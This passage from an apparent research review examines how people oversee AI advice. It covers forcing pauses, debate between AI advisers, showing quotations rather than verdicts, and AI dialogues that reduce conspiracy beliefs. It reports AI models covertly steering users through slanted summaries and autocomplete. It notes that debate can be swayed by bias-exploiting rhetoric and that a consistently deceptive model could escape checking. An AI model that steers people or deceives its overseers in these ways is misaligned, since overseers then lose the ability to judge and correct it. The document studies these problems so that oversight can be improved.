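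Uneven dropout may have biased all of these results. In the group without AI, 94% of participants finished, compared with 83% of those who could click for it, 70% of those who had to consult it and 65% of those who got the reflective version. The sessions with compulsory AI took almost ten minutes instead of six. If the people who gave up were the most prone to bias, the remaining group would look less biased even if Pip had no effect. BIT calculated that, on the worst assumptions, some of the effects could shrink a great deal or reverse.

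The choices were hypothetical too. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people decide on a charitable donation after talking to a chatbot, another person or no one. People rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human adviser, but donations did not differ between the groups. Donations have no correct answer, so this wasn't a test of debiasing, but it suggests that advice people rate highly in an experiment may not change what they do with money.

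### Why questions did less than answers

A second experiment from the same year found the same pattern. In *GenAI Improves Decision-Making* (Wyszynski, Westermann and colleagues, International Conference on Information Systems, 2025), 434 people made decisions before and after a single exchange with ChatGPT. Some used it with a standard system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), others with one designed to induce reflection. The standard version significantly reduced the effect of biases in every scenario. The researchers expected the reflective prompt to reduce it further, but it did not. Since everyone used ChatGPT between decisions, part of the improvement could have come from deciding a second time.

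It is too early to conclude that questions don't work. BIT's reflective AI asked general questions, such as "What are we assuming is true here from the start?", which help only people who already have the relevant knowledge but failed to use it. Someone who has no idea how many babies are born each day can reflect on their assumptions for a long time without getting closer to the answer, 9,900.

More specific questions have done better. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment, partly by the same researchers, in which an AI turned its assessment of an argument into a question. People were better at telling sound arguments from unsound ones when the AI did this than when it explained its assessment or gave no feedback.

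But an assistant needs its own view to choose a specific question. If it asks Lena how often pumps with older seals fail, it has already decided which page matters. An assistant that only asks questions can still steer her, just as a lawyer can lead a witness without asserting anything. Lena may find this harder to resist than open advice because the conclusion will feel like her own. The vague questions are less likely to steer her, but they also did little good.

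### Making people think before they accept advice

A forced pause doesn't require the assistant to have an opinion. Psychologists often distinguish fast, automatic thinking from slower, deliberate thinking, and a cognitive forcing function is anything that interrupts the fast kind at the moment of decision. Examples include checklists, "diagnostic time-outs" and having to rule out an alternative explicitly. Doctors used cognitive forcing functions before anyone applied them to AI.

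*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. Its 199 participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to click to see them, make their own decision first and then revise it, or wait 30 seconds while the AI supposedly processed the picture. The three forcing designs did about equally well.

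When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time and found the right ingredient only 8% of the time. With forcing, they followed it 48% of the time and were right 27% of the time. People with no AI were right on 49% of the same questions, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

Forcing did not improve overall accuracy, which was 57% with AI and forcing, 56% with AI alone, and 42% with no AI. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, these averages imply that forcing made people about five points less accurate when the AI was right. An overseer whose main job is to catch rare, serious errors might well accept that loss in return for being more accurate when the AI is wrong.

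Having a view of one's own doesn't stop the advice from pulling on it, either. Researchers measure this pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If Lena writes down 50%, sees the agent's 90% and settles on 70%, the weight she gives the agent's estimate is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an average weight of 0.51 among pathology experts who had made their own baseline judgment, and found that advice influenced them more under time pressure. Moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is about as reliable as you are, but a mistake if the adviser is less reliable. The average doesn't show how well the experts distinguished between these cases.

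### Longer tasks and higher stakes

Picking an ingredient takes seconds, but many overseers now review long plans and drafts. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing on this longer work. Their 214 participants reviewed an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error. Before giving their final assessment, one group had to pick a step in the plan and say what the AI had assumed in taking it. A second group had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both exercises, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

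People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than people who imagined changes, but neither group differed significantly from people who just clicked. Ghosh and colleagues recommend the assumptions exercise, and their raw figures favour it. In their adjusted analysis, however, the odds of accurate feedback were less than half as high after that exercise as after none. The adjusted analysis also shows people being more accurate on flawed plans, while the raw figures show them being less accurate. The most likely explanation is that one of the analyses has right and wrong answers reversed. If the error is in the adjusted analysis, the assumptions exercise works better than the raw comparison suggests. Until someone settles this, the study is weak support for either exercise.

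Vejandla and colleagues (2026) also tested three forcing interventions, with 373 people who made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatric emergencies. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues' summary, none reduced the bias that the AI's recommendations introduced, particularly among people with a low "need for cognition", who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. This may be because a pause helps only if the person has better information than the AI's opinion to rely on. Anyone can look at a plate again and see the rice, but someone who isn't sure how dangerous a stranger is may think hard and still find the AI's opinion the best information available.

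Poonsiriwong and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and research a presentation with a chatbot that sometimes steered them, for example by favouring a particular product. People with no protection followed the steered recommendations 71.7% of the time. A warning from a separate program at the moment of steering reduced this to 53.7%. When people also had to write a reply to the warning, the rate was 63.0%, not significantly different from either of the other two. With only 30 people in each group, the study can't show that requiring a reply did harm, but it gives no reason to require one.

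*Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models in decisions, cites findings that forcing people to pause can make automation bias worse. It mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. The permission prompts in Anthropic's coding agent also force users to pause, and users approve nearly all of them.

### What the effort costs

Forcing is more demanding, and people tend to like it less. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people rated the forcing designs as more complex. On average, they trusted and liked these designs only slightly less, and those differences could be due to chance. But people who trusted and liked their system more did worse when it was wrong. A company that picks the design its users rate highest may therefore pick the one with which they miss the most errors.

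In the experiment with writing tasks, ratings were also a poor guide to accuracy. People found doing both exercises more helpful than doing either alone, but doing both did not clearly improve accuracy. The assumptions exercise felt less demanding than the combination, and overall mental workload did not differ significantly between any of the groups, so forcing need not be exhausting, though one person in a follow-up interview called the assumptions exercise "more annoying than helpful".

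An employer can require a pause before a decision, but the maker of a consumer app can't. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes one researcher's view that doctors and lawyers may tolerate such friction, while ordinary users typically abandon systems that demand mental effort.

Forcing may also mainly help the people who need it least. Buçinca and colleagues found that when the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people with a high need for cognition. Among the rest, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups gained about equally on the easier half of the task, finding the ingredient. An employer who relies on forcing should check whether it helps the reviewers who defer most, not just whether it helps on average.

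Little is known about whether the effort has lasting effects. Neither Buçinca and colleagues nor Ghosh and colleagues report how people judged later without the AI. Thinking first may help people learn. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which people retained knowledge from an AI's recommendations only when they actively considered them. Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* describes research in which people who had written essays alone before using AI had better recall than people who had used it from the start. However, people who remember more aren't necessarily less biased.

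### When the corrector is biased too

Correction makes an overseer more accurate only if the corrector is less biased than she is, and language models have biases of their own. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) asked five models thousands of yes-or-no reasoning questions and how sure they were of each answer. The models overestimated their chance of being right by 20 (OpenAI's o1) to 60 (GPT-3.5) percentage points. People who answered a sample of the same questions were about as accurate as GPT-4o but much less overconfident. They were right 66% of the time and thought they were right 70% of the time.

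In a second experiment, people answered, saw a model's answer and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose by between 5.6 and 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose by more. Overconfidence increased by 4.2 points when they saw only the model's answer and by 7.6 points when they also saw the model's confidence. Showing the model's confidence made people more confident but did not significantly improve their accuracy.

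A rough calculation shows how much this overconfidence matters. Someone who is right 66% of the time and always says 70% has a Brier score of 0.226 (lower is better). If she sees the model's answer and confidence, she might be right 72% of the time but say 84%, which gives 0.216. Saying 72% would have given 0.202. She still does slightly better than without the model, but overconfidence removes more than half of the possible gain.

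The effect was strongest in people who had been unsure to begin with, and those who were already confident hardly changed. When a model was less than 90% sure, its answers did not improve accuracy, but people still became more confident. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ with current ones. But the mechanism doesn't depend on a particular model, since people will become overconfident whenever they take an adviser's certainty at face value.

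An overseer who becomes too sure also stops saying "I don't know", which is a useful verdict. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that access to AI advice nearly eliminated people's willingness to withhold an answer, even though the advice was usually wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them consult and follow the AI less and improved their accuracy, but they still withheld answers far less often than people without AI. For Lena, "I don't know" means passing the report to a colleague or asking for more tests, and an assistant that always has an answer makes her less likely to do either.

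A biased corrector can strengthen a bias people already have. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People tend to neglect base rates, here by forgetting that colds are much more common than dengue. When the AI's training data contained too many dengue cases, that tendency and the AI's bias reinforced each other. An AI trained on balanced data helped correct the tendency. Users had no way to inspect the training data.

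Advice from an AI can also create bias. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. With recommendations from a biased system, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same system only flagged features of the case and did not recommend an action, their decisions remained unbiased.

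The damage grows when many overseers use the same assistant. Suppose four reviewers estimate the probability of a conclusion at 40%, 60%, 45% and 55%, when the correct figure is 50%, and each then moves halfway towards the assistant's figure. If the assistant's figure is 50%, their mean squared error falls from 62.5 to about 16. If it is 80%, their average estimate rises to 65% and their mean squared error to about 241. In both cases their estimates end up twice as close together. Their employer might take the closer agreement as a sign of better judgment, even when the reviewers have all moved towards the same wrong figure.

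Having overseers record their own estimates first is useful even if the pause does little to protect them, because the employer could then see how far the assistant shifts their estimates and whether it keeps shifting them in the same direction. If it does, the overseers may share a bias that the assistant is correcting, or the assistant may be passing on a bias of its own. Only cases with known answers can show which.

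## What the assistant shows: both sides, evidence or a verdict

An assistant that lets the overseer record her own estimate first still has to show her something afterwards. It could give the engineer Lena a verdict on the pump report, with or without its reasons. It could set the best case for blaming the seals beside the best case for clearing them. Or it could give her the relevant failure records and log entries and let her draw her own conclusion. The same analysis could produce any of these, so the designer is choosing how much of it she sees. In experiments, people are better at resisting a wrong AI when they see less of its conclusion, but they usually gain less from it when it is right.

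### Considering the opposite

Showing people the other side can reduce their bias. *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) argued that several biases arise because people don't consider possibilities at odds with what they currently believe. One of its two experiments looked at how people take in new evidence on social issues, and the other at how they test a first impression of someone's personality. In both, the researchers either told people to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility stand out. This reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

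This is probably because biased people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair doesn't give them anything to do differently. Lena would readily agree that she should judge the seals fairly, but if someone asks her what the failure records would look like if the seals were fine, she has to check the records.

The technique may also work on professionals. *Have you considered the opposite?* describes an experiment with 100 sworn police officers, in which some were told to consider the opposite and the others were not. The abstract describes the debiasing effect as promising. But the researchers measured the alternative hypotheses that officers came up with, and an officer who lists more explanations of a crime can still settle on the wrong one.

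Considering the opposite works only as well as the person can imagine the opposite. Lena may not know enough about power supplies to make a decent case against them. A language model can write a case for either answer in seconds, which spares her the hardest part of the exercise. But she also loses the practice, so she might be no better at arguing against herself without the assistant.

The model's opposing case can be weak for the same reason hers would be. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) tested eleven language models on a puzzle that psychologists first used on people. The model gets three numbers that fit a hidden rule, proposes more sets of three, learns whether each one fits, and then guesses the rule. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6 and suspects "even numbers going up by two" can keep proposing sets like 10, 12, 14 without discovering that the rule is just "going up". The models often proposed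 sets that would confirm their guess. Prompting them to consider counterexamples raised the share of rules they discovered from 42% to 56% on average. So an assistant that has already settled on the power supply should probably try to refute that conclusion before it writes the case for the other side.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues tested whether such arguments help people who are checking a model that is usually right. In their first study, 192 participants each answered four hard questions with two possible answers. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The model's answer was right on exactly three of the four. Participants first gave a probability unaided, then questioned the model as they liked and gave a new probability. Before the conversation, half of them also read arguments for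 both answers, written by a model.

Both groups tended to move towards the model's answer, but the people who had read both arguments moved less. On average, their odds on that answer roughly tripled, while the other group's rose about fivefold. Someone who started at 50% would end up at about 74% with both arguments and 83% without them.

When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison in advance, which makes it weaker evidence. Across all questions, accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the planned tests found no significant benefit. Participants as a whole scored 71%, lower than if they had accepted the model's answer every time.

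The arguments also made people's probability estimates worse. The average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.376 with them and 0.329 without. These figures are probably on Brier's original scale, which doubles the numbers for questions with two answers. On the usual scale, someone who was always completely certain and was right 73% of the time would score only 0.27. Recchia and colleagues point out that the people who had not read both arguments trusted the model more, and that the model was right three times out of four. With a less reliable model, the people who read both arguments might do better.

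Recchia and colleagues also predicted that the arguments would help people tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. This would have widened the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, but the researchers found no significant evidence that it did. The arguments may therefore have mainly made people less willing to trust the model's answers in general, rather than better at telling which were right.

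In 72 conversations, people answered correctly although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model supported the right answer when questioned. In 40, people caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. That is real checking, but it depends on the model contradicting itself, and a model that was consistently mistaken or deceived people competently might not. The models were 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, now several generations old. Today's models are right more often and probably contradict themselves less, so overseers may have fewer errors to catch but also fewer contradictions to help them find those errors.

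### Researching an answer after seeing it

Perhaps people need outside sources more than arguments. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, gave another probability, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and gave a final probability. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always. It was again right 75% of the time.

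Half of the participants also got a list from GPT-4 of things to look up to check its answer. One question asked which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. The translations differed by a single word, and GPT-4 sensibly suggested looking up the exact meanings of the two words that differed. Overall, however, the lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Among the first 67 participants, people with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for each right answer and changed some of the instructions. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to be useful to a non-expert.

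More worryingly, people were surer of GPT-4's answer after their research than before, even when the answer was wrong, and the bonus did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues interpret the increase as confirmation bias. They suggest that people grew more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, whether or not the claim mattered. In the funeral question, for example, GPT-4 correctly explained that the opening words mean "At the funeral, I". A participant could confirm this in a dictionary and feel reassured, but both options open with the same words, so the translation does not help to choose between them.

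Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 went wrong on the questions where the easiest sources to find are misleading. In that case, an unbiased researcher would also have grown surer of the wrong answer. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed a large group who did the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer first.

A small comparison group of ten people worked with web search alone and averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied far more. The best two got 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, and the worst two got 50% and 58%. With only ten people, the wider spread may be luck, but it is what we would expect if seeing the AI's answer first pulled people towards the model's own accuracy of 75%, raising the lowest scores and lowering the highest.

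Hiding the verdict until later would not fully solve this problem, because overseers can often guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone checking whether a powerful model is telling the truth when it claims to share its developers' aims. She can predict the model's answer, and she knows that it is usually right about other things and that her employer would like the answer to be yes.

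### Two advisers instead of one

In debate, two AIs argue for different answers and can attack each other's claims before a human judge decides. Supporters hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

Early results depended on whether humans or AIs were debating. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges answered questions about stories that the debaters could quote as evidence. When humans argued, judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after hearing a single adviser, who might be arguing for the wrong answer. When AIs argued, the figures were 78% and 80%. The AI debaters quoted less than half as much evidence as the humans and often repeated it. The single AI adviser also misled judges less than a human one, because it was much worse at arguing convincingly for a wrong answer, a weakness that was unlikely to last.

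AI debate did better with a newer model, GPT-4o. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested whether debate would help people who already had strong views. The researchers screened 650 people and chose 68 judges, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer germs than surgical ones. They gave a verdict before and after three rounds with either two AI debaters or a single AI adviser. All the AIs could cite reference sources, and the single adviser argued for the right answer about half the time.

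| Judges | Accuracy before and after debate | Accuracy before and after a single adviser | Debate's lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 4.7 points (not significant) |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% | 10 points |

Both groups of judges gained about seven points from debate. The abstract makes the gain sound three times as large for mainstream judges because it presents debate's leads over the single adviser, 15.2 and 4.7 points, as improvements. Those leads differ because the single adviser made mainstream judges worse and sceptical judges better. When the adviser argued against a correct first verdict, only 39.5% of mainstream judges' final verdicts were still correct, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. The sceptics may just have been harder to persuade, although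 when they were wrong and the adviser was right, it won them over nearly as often as it did mainstream judges.

It is also unclear how much bias there was to correct. Sceptical judges started out almost as accurate as mainstream ones, so their general views about the pandemic had caused few extra errors on these particular claims. The experiment shows that debate helps people with strong opinions, but it is weaker evidence that debate removes the errors those opinions cause.

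Debate's advantage came mostly from judges keeping verdicts that were already right. Judges who were very confident at the start changed 13.1% of their correct verdicts to wrong ones after a debate, compared with 26.7% after hearing from a single adviser. They corrected 33.3% of their wrong verdicts after a debate and 41.9% after a single adviser, but that difference could be due to chance. Among less confident judges, the difference in corrections was not significant either. If Lena has been wrong about the seals for weeks, debate may be no better than one good adviser at changing her mind.

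Judges' probabilities were also more accurate with debate than with the single adviser, with Brier scores of 0.231 and 0.335 respectively (lower is better). The debaters relied mainly on evidence. Two AI raters agreed that conflicting evidence played a part in about two-thirds of debates, while appeals to emotion were rare. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, a later version that also covers climate change, gives debate's lead as 4 to 10 points across the two topics, so the COVID-19 result may be near the top of the range.

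However, an adviser that argues for a falsehood half the time is a weak baseline. Recchia and colleagues say they know of no published test in which human judges overseeing a modern frontier model did better with an oversight method of this kind than by consulting the model's sincere answer. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) also found that rhetorical styles designed to exploit biases moved judges' verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not that side was right.

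### Evidence without a verdict

The Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison of what to show people. Their AI checked a sentence in fixed steps. It split the sentence into separate claims, searched the web for evidence for and against each one, picked out quotations, and explained what they implied for each claim. It then gave verdicts on each claim and on the whole sentence, along with a confidence figure. Because the output always had the same parts, the researchers could show some and hide others.

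The study compared ten groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two full write-ups arguing for opposite verdicts, a kind of one-round debate. The results below are for the 280 sentences the AI was least sure about, on which it was only 60.5% accurate.

| What people saw | Accuracy overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
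|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | no significant change | no significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3%* | 79.3%* | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotations, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86%* | about 45%* |
| Two opposing write-ups | 64.9% | no significant change | no significant change |

An asterisk marks a significant difference from people with no help. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give the unaided accuracy as 69.3% in one place, but 67.3% fits their other numbers.

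Search results with quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. They improved accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped more when it was right but greatly reduced accuracy when it was wrong, so the two effects nearly cancelled out. People over-relied on the AI even though they were shown several on-screen warnings that its output could be misleading and were offered a bonus for accuracy.

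Quotations probably did no harm because an AI can reach a wrong verdict from good material. If it finds the right page and misreads it, someone who sees only the page can still read it correctly. Jain and colleagues similarly note that the evidence may have been sound in cases where the verdict was not. If Lena's assistant found the maintenance log but misunderstood how it records repairs and wrongly cleared the seals, she would be better off with the log alone.

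Some of the benefit may also have come from people spending longer on each sentence. All forms of help slowed them down, and search results and quotations were among the slowest.

The opposing write-ups had no measurable effect. People may have ignored them, since they were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides. This was a weak version of debate, without replies or questions from the judge, so it doesn't contradict the COVID-19 results. But it shows that presenting both cases is not enough if the reader gives up on both.

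The success of quotations may not be reliable. The p-value was 0.023, but the researchers compared nine kinds of help with none, so one result of this size could easily turn up by chance. They then repeated the quotation condition with a larger pool, where individual accuracy on the same sentences was 75.1%. Practice may explain that result, because many of these people had done the task before. In a third round, people with that kind of practice reached 74.1% with no help.

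The third round matters more for employers. In that round, quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and the fullest output, which included verdicts and confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. Practice also explains part of the experiments' best result, 91.3% accuracy, which came from dividing the sentences between the AI and people with quotations. Jain and colleagues compared this with the 89.3% reached with unaided people from the first round. With unaided people from the third round, who had practised, the combined figure was 90.3%, so at most about one point of the gain is clearly due to the quotations.

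The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and it checked sentences that Gemini had written in late 2023 and early 2024. A current model would presumably find better evidence and be right more often. Higher accuracy would make its verdicts more useful, but it would also give people more reason to read only the verdict.

### Choosing the evidence also steers

Evidence shown without a verdict can still mislead, because somebody has to choose it. Suppose the pump records contain ten independent findings, five that each double the odds that the seals are to blame and five that each halve them. Someone who starts at 50% and reads all ten ends up at 50%. If Lena also starts at 50%, but the assistant shows her only four of the findings that double the odds and one that halves them, she ends up at 8 to 1, or 89%. She has reasoned correctly from true findings, so a course on bias would not have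 protected her.

Summaries give an assistant even more scope to influence the reader, because it also chooses the words. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025) studied summaries by language models that had not been asked to slant them. The models changed the overall sentiment of the text in about 26% of cases, for instance from neutral to positive, and about 10% of summaries relied too heavily on the early part of the text.

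The researchers also tested whether such changes affect decisions. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes how 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. Those who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, and those who read the originals in 52%. (The university calls this "32% more likely". The gap is 32 percentage points, which makes it a relative increase of about 62%.)

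This result overstates the usual effect, because the researchers deliberately picked summaries that had changed the framing drastically, such as from negative to positive. An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), found such reversals in only about 2% to 4% of product-review summaries, depending on the model. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably make people less keen to buy. The models were also small or old, and GPT-3.5 was the best known of them.

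A change in sentiment isn't always a distortion, either. In one example from the earlier version, a reviewer likes a tablet's apps and price, complains about its storage and battery, and returns it. An automatic classifier rated the review neutral and its summary negative, but the summary includes both the good and bad points and accurately reports the return. A reader deciding whether to buy the tablet might find the summary fairer than those ratings suggest.

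The study shows that a bad summary can change decisions, and that models sometimes write bad summaries without being told to. It doesn't show how often an ordinary summary would mislead an overseer. Lena could be more vulnerable to bad summaries than shoppers are, because she relies on summaries of documents too long to read and may never see the originals.

Telling an assistant to stay neutral may not remove its bias. The San Diego researchers tried a prompt that told the model to be an unbiased summariser, cover every part of the text and keep its sentiment. For one model, the share of summaries with changed sentiment went from 14.5% to 15.2% on product reviews and from 21.9% to 21.0% on news interviews. The share of review summaries that leaned on the beginning of the text rose from 7.0% to 22.9%. Lord and colleagues had found something similar in people, who did less well when told to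 be fair than when given something specific to do.

More specific instructions had side effects as well. One method gave the beginning, middle and end of a text equal space in the summary. The summaries then matched the whole text better, but twice as many favoured the beginning over the middle. None of the 18 remedies the researchers tried worked for every model and every kind of bias. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, but a developer would have to measure that.

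Warning the overseer is easier, but it seems to be weak protection. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking with an AI that suggested text favouring one side. Their opinions moved towards that side without their noticing. According to the abstract, which appears in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, warning people before or after they used the assistant did not reduce the shift. Reading a summary is different from writing an argument, and the same suggestions had less influence as static text. But in either case a warning gives people little to act on. Lena may know that a summary could be slanted, but not which way or by how much.

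Verbatim quotations are better than summaries. In the DeepMind experiments, software checked that each quotation came from the web page, so the AI could not invent or reword it. The AI could still leave evidence out. Quotations did no harm there when the AI's verdict was wrong, but its developers had trained it to look for evidence on both sides. None of the ten groups saw only quotations that an AI had picked to support one answer. Until someone runs that experiment, this encouraging result applies only to an assistant that is trying to be accurate, and an overseer can't always tell whether hers is.

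Debate addresses omission more directly, because each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other leaves out. In the example with ten findings, an opponent who showed Lena the five missing findings, four in the seals' favour and one against, would bring her back to 50%. This works only if the opponent has come across them. Two copies of the same model may overlook the same page, in which case their disagreement would make the search look more thorough than it was.

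In the assistant's defense, Lena selects evidence badly herself, since she skimmed the one page that cleared the seals. So we should compare an assistant's selection with what she would have read without it, rather than with a perfectly balanced file. A biased assistant can still help if its biases differ from hers, though every reviewer who uses it is exposed to the same biases. Publishing the rule it uses to pick evidence would make those biases easier to detect but would not remove them.

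The choice between these forms depends partly on which errors matter most. If the AI is nearly always right and its mistakes do little harm, showing its verdict saves time and gives people the most help on the cases it gets right. If an overseer is there to catch rare, serious mistakes, it is better to show her quotations with links to the originals first, and the AI's verdict only after she has reached her own. Experienced reviewers may need neither, so an employer should keep testing whether the assistance still improves their decisions.

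## Persuading people out of false beliefs

An assistant that thinks the overseer is wrong can present evidence, but it can also ask why she believes what she does and argue against her reasons. Lena, an engineer, has suspected the pump seals for weeks. If an assistant talked her out of that suspicion, she would read this report, and later ones about the same pumps, more fairly.

Psychologists long expected arguments to do little to change beliefs that people were committed to. One popular theory held that some false beliefs resist evidence because they meet a psychological need, such as the need to feel safe or unique. Experiments with AI since 2024 have weakened that theory. But they have also shown that people can give up a false belief for months without getting better at recognising the next one, which is a problem for overseers.

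### How a corrective dialogue works

Most of this research builds on a pair of experiments from 2024. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory.

1. The participant described the theory in her own words, along with the evidence that had convinced her.
2. The model, GPT-4 Turbo, condensed this into one sentence, and she rated how likely it was to be true on a scale from 0 to 100.
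3. The model received her belief, her reasons and her rating, with an instruction to persuade her that the theory was wrong. It answered the points she had raised, often at a length of several hundred words, and she replied. They did this three times, which took about eight minutes.
4. She rated the same sentence again. In the first experiment, she also rated it 10 days and two months later.

A control group talked to the model about something else, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. In the first experiment, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group, and in the second by 12.3 points more, roughly a fifth of the belief people started with. The effect had not measurably shrunk two months later. Even if everyone who skipped the follow-up had gone back to their old belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

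These are large effects for eight minutes of conversation, though most participants still leaned towards their theory afterwards. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The model's arguments also appear to have been honest. A professional fact-checker rated 127 of 128 sampled claims true and the other misleading.

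The conversations slightly reduced belief in theories that nobody had discussed. Across 15 well-known conspiracy theories, average belief fell by about 3 points and was still about 2.5 points below its starting level two months later. Participants may have learned something general about weighing such claims, but because all 15 theories were false, merely becoming warier of conspiracy theories would have produced the same result. The misinformation game *Bad News* had the same weakness.

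A few participants named a theory that was true, such as the CIA's secret mind-control experiments, and their belief in it did not fall. This is reassuring about GPT-4 Turbo, which had accurate information about the history, but it is little evidence of whether the participants could have told a true theory from a false one without the model.

### What makes the arguments work

People might have changed their minds because of the evidence, or because the AI seemed neutral, was pleasant to talk to or wore them down. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations by randomly assigning 1,290 believers to eight versions of the procedure. Two versions changed only how the researchers measured belief, which made no detectable difference, while the others changed the conversation itself.

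| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. Without facts, the AI told more stories and talked more about the harm that conspiracy theories do, and it changed people's beliefs far less. (An earlier version of *Just the facts*, with 1,297 participants, reported no effect in that condition, and some later papers repeat this.) The other ingredients may still matter a little, because each comparison could reliably detect only differences of at least six or seven points, more than half of the whole effect.

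A second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, tested whether reducing belief required a conversation. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a dialogue, 11.8 after a single message that answered the person's stated reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about something unrelated. A single message therefore seems to produce most of the reduction. That would help an overseer's employer, since a colleague can check one written argument much more easily than a long exchange.

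People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but the effect was still nearly 11 points among those with relatively low trust. So deference to AI explains at most part of the result. Costello and colleagues suggest that human persuaders might do as well if they could supply comparable evidence.

### Arguing before the facts are in

A model arguing against an old conspiracy theory can draw on decades of rebuttals, but an overseer often has to judge something new. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) examined a situation closer to the overseer's. It reports one experiment run within days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and another run about a week after the murder of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the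 first event and 1,042 with such views about the second.

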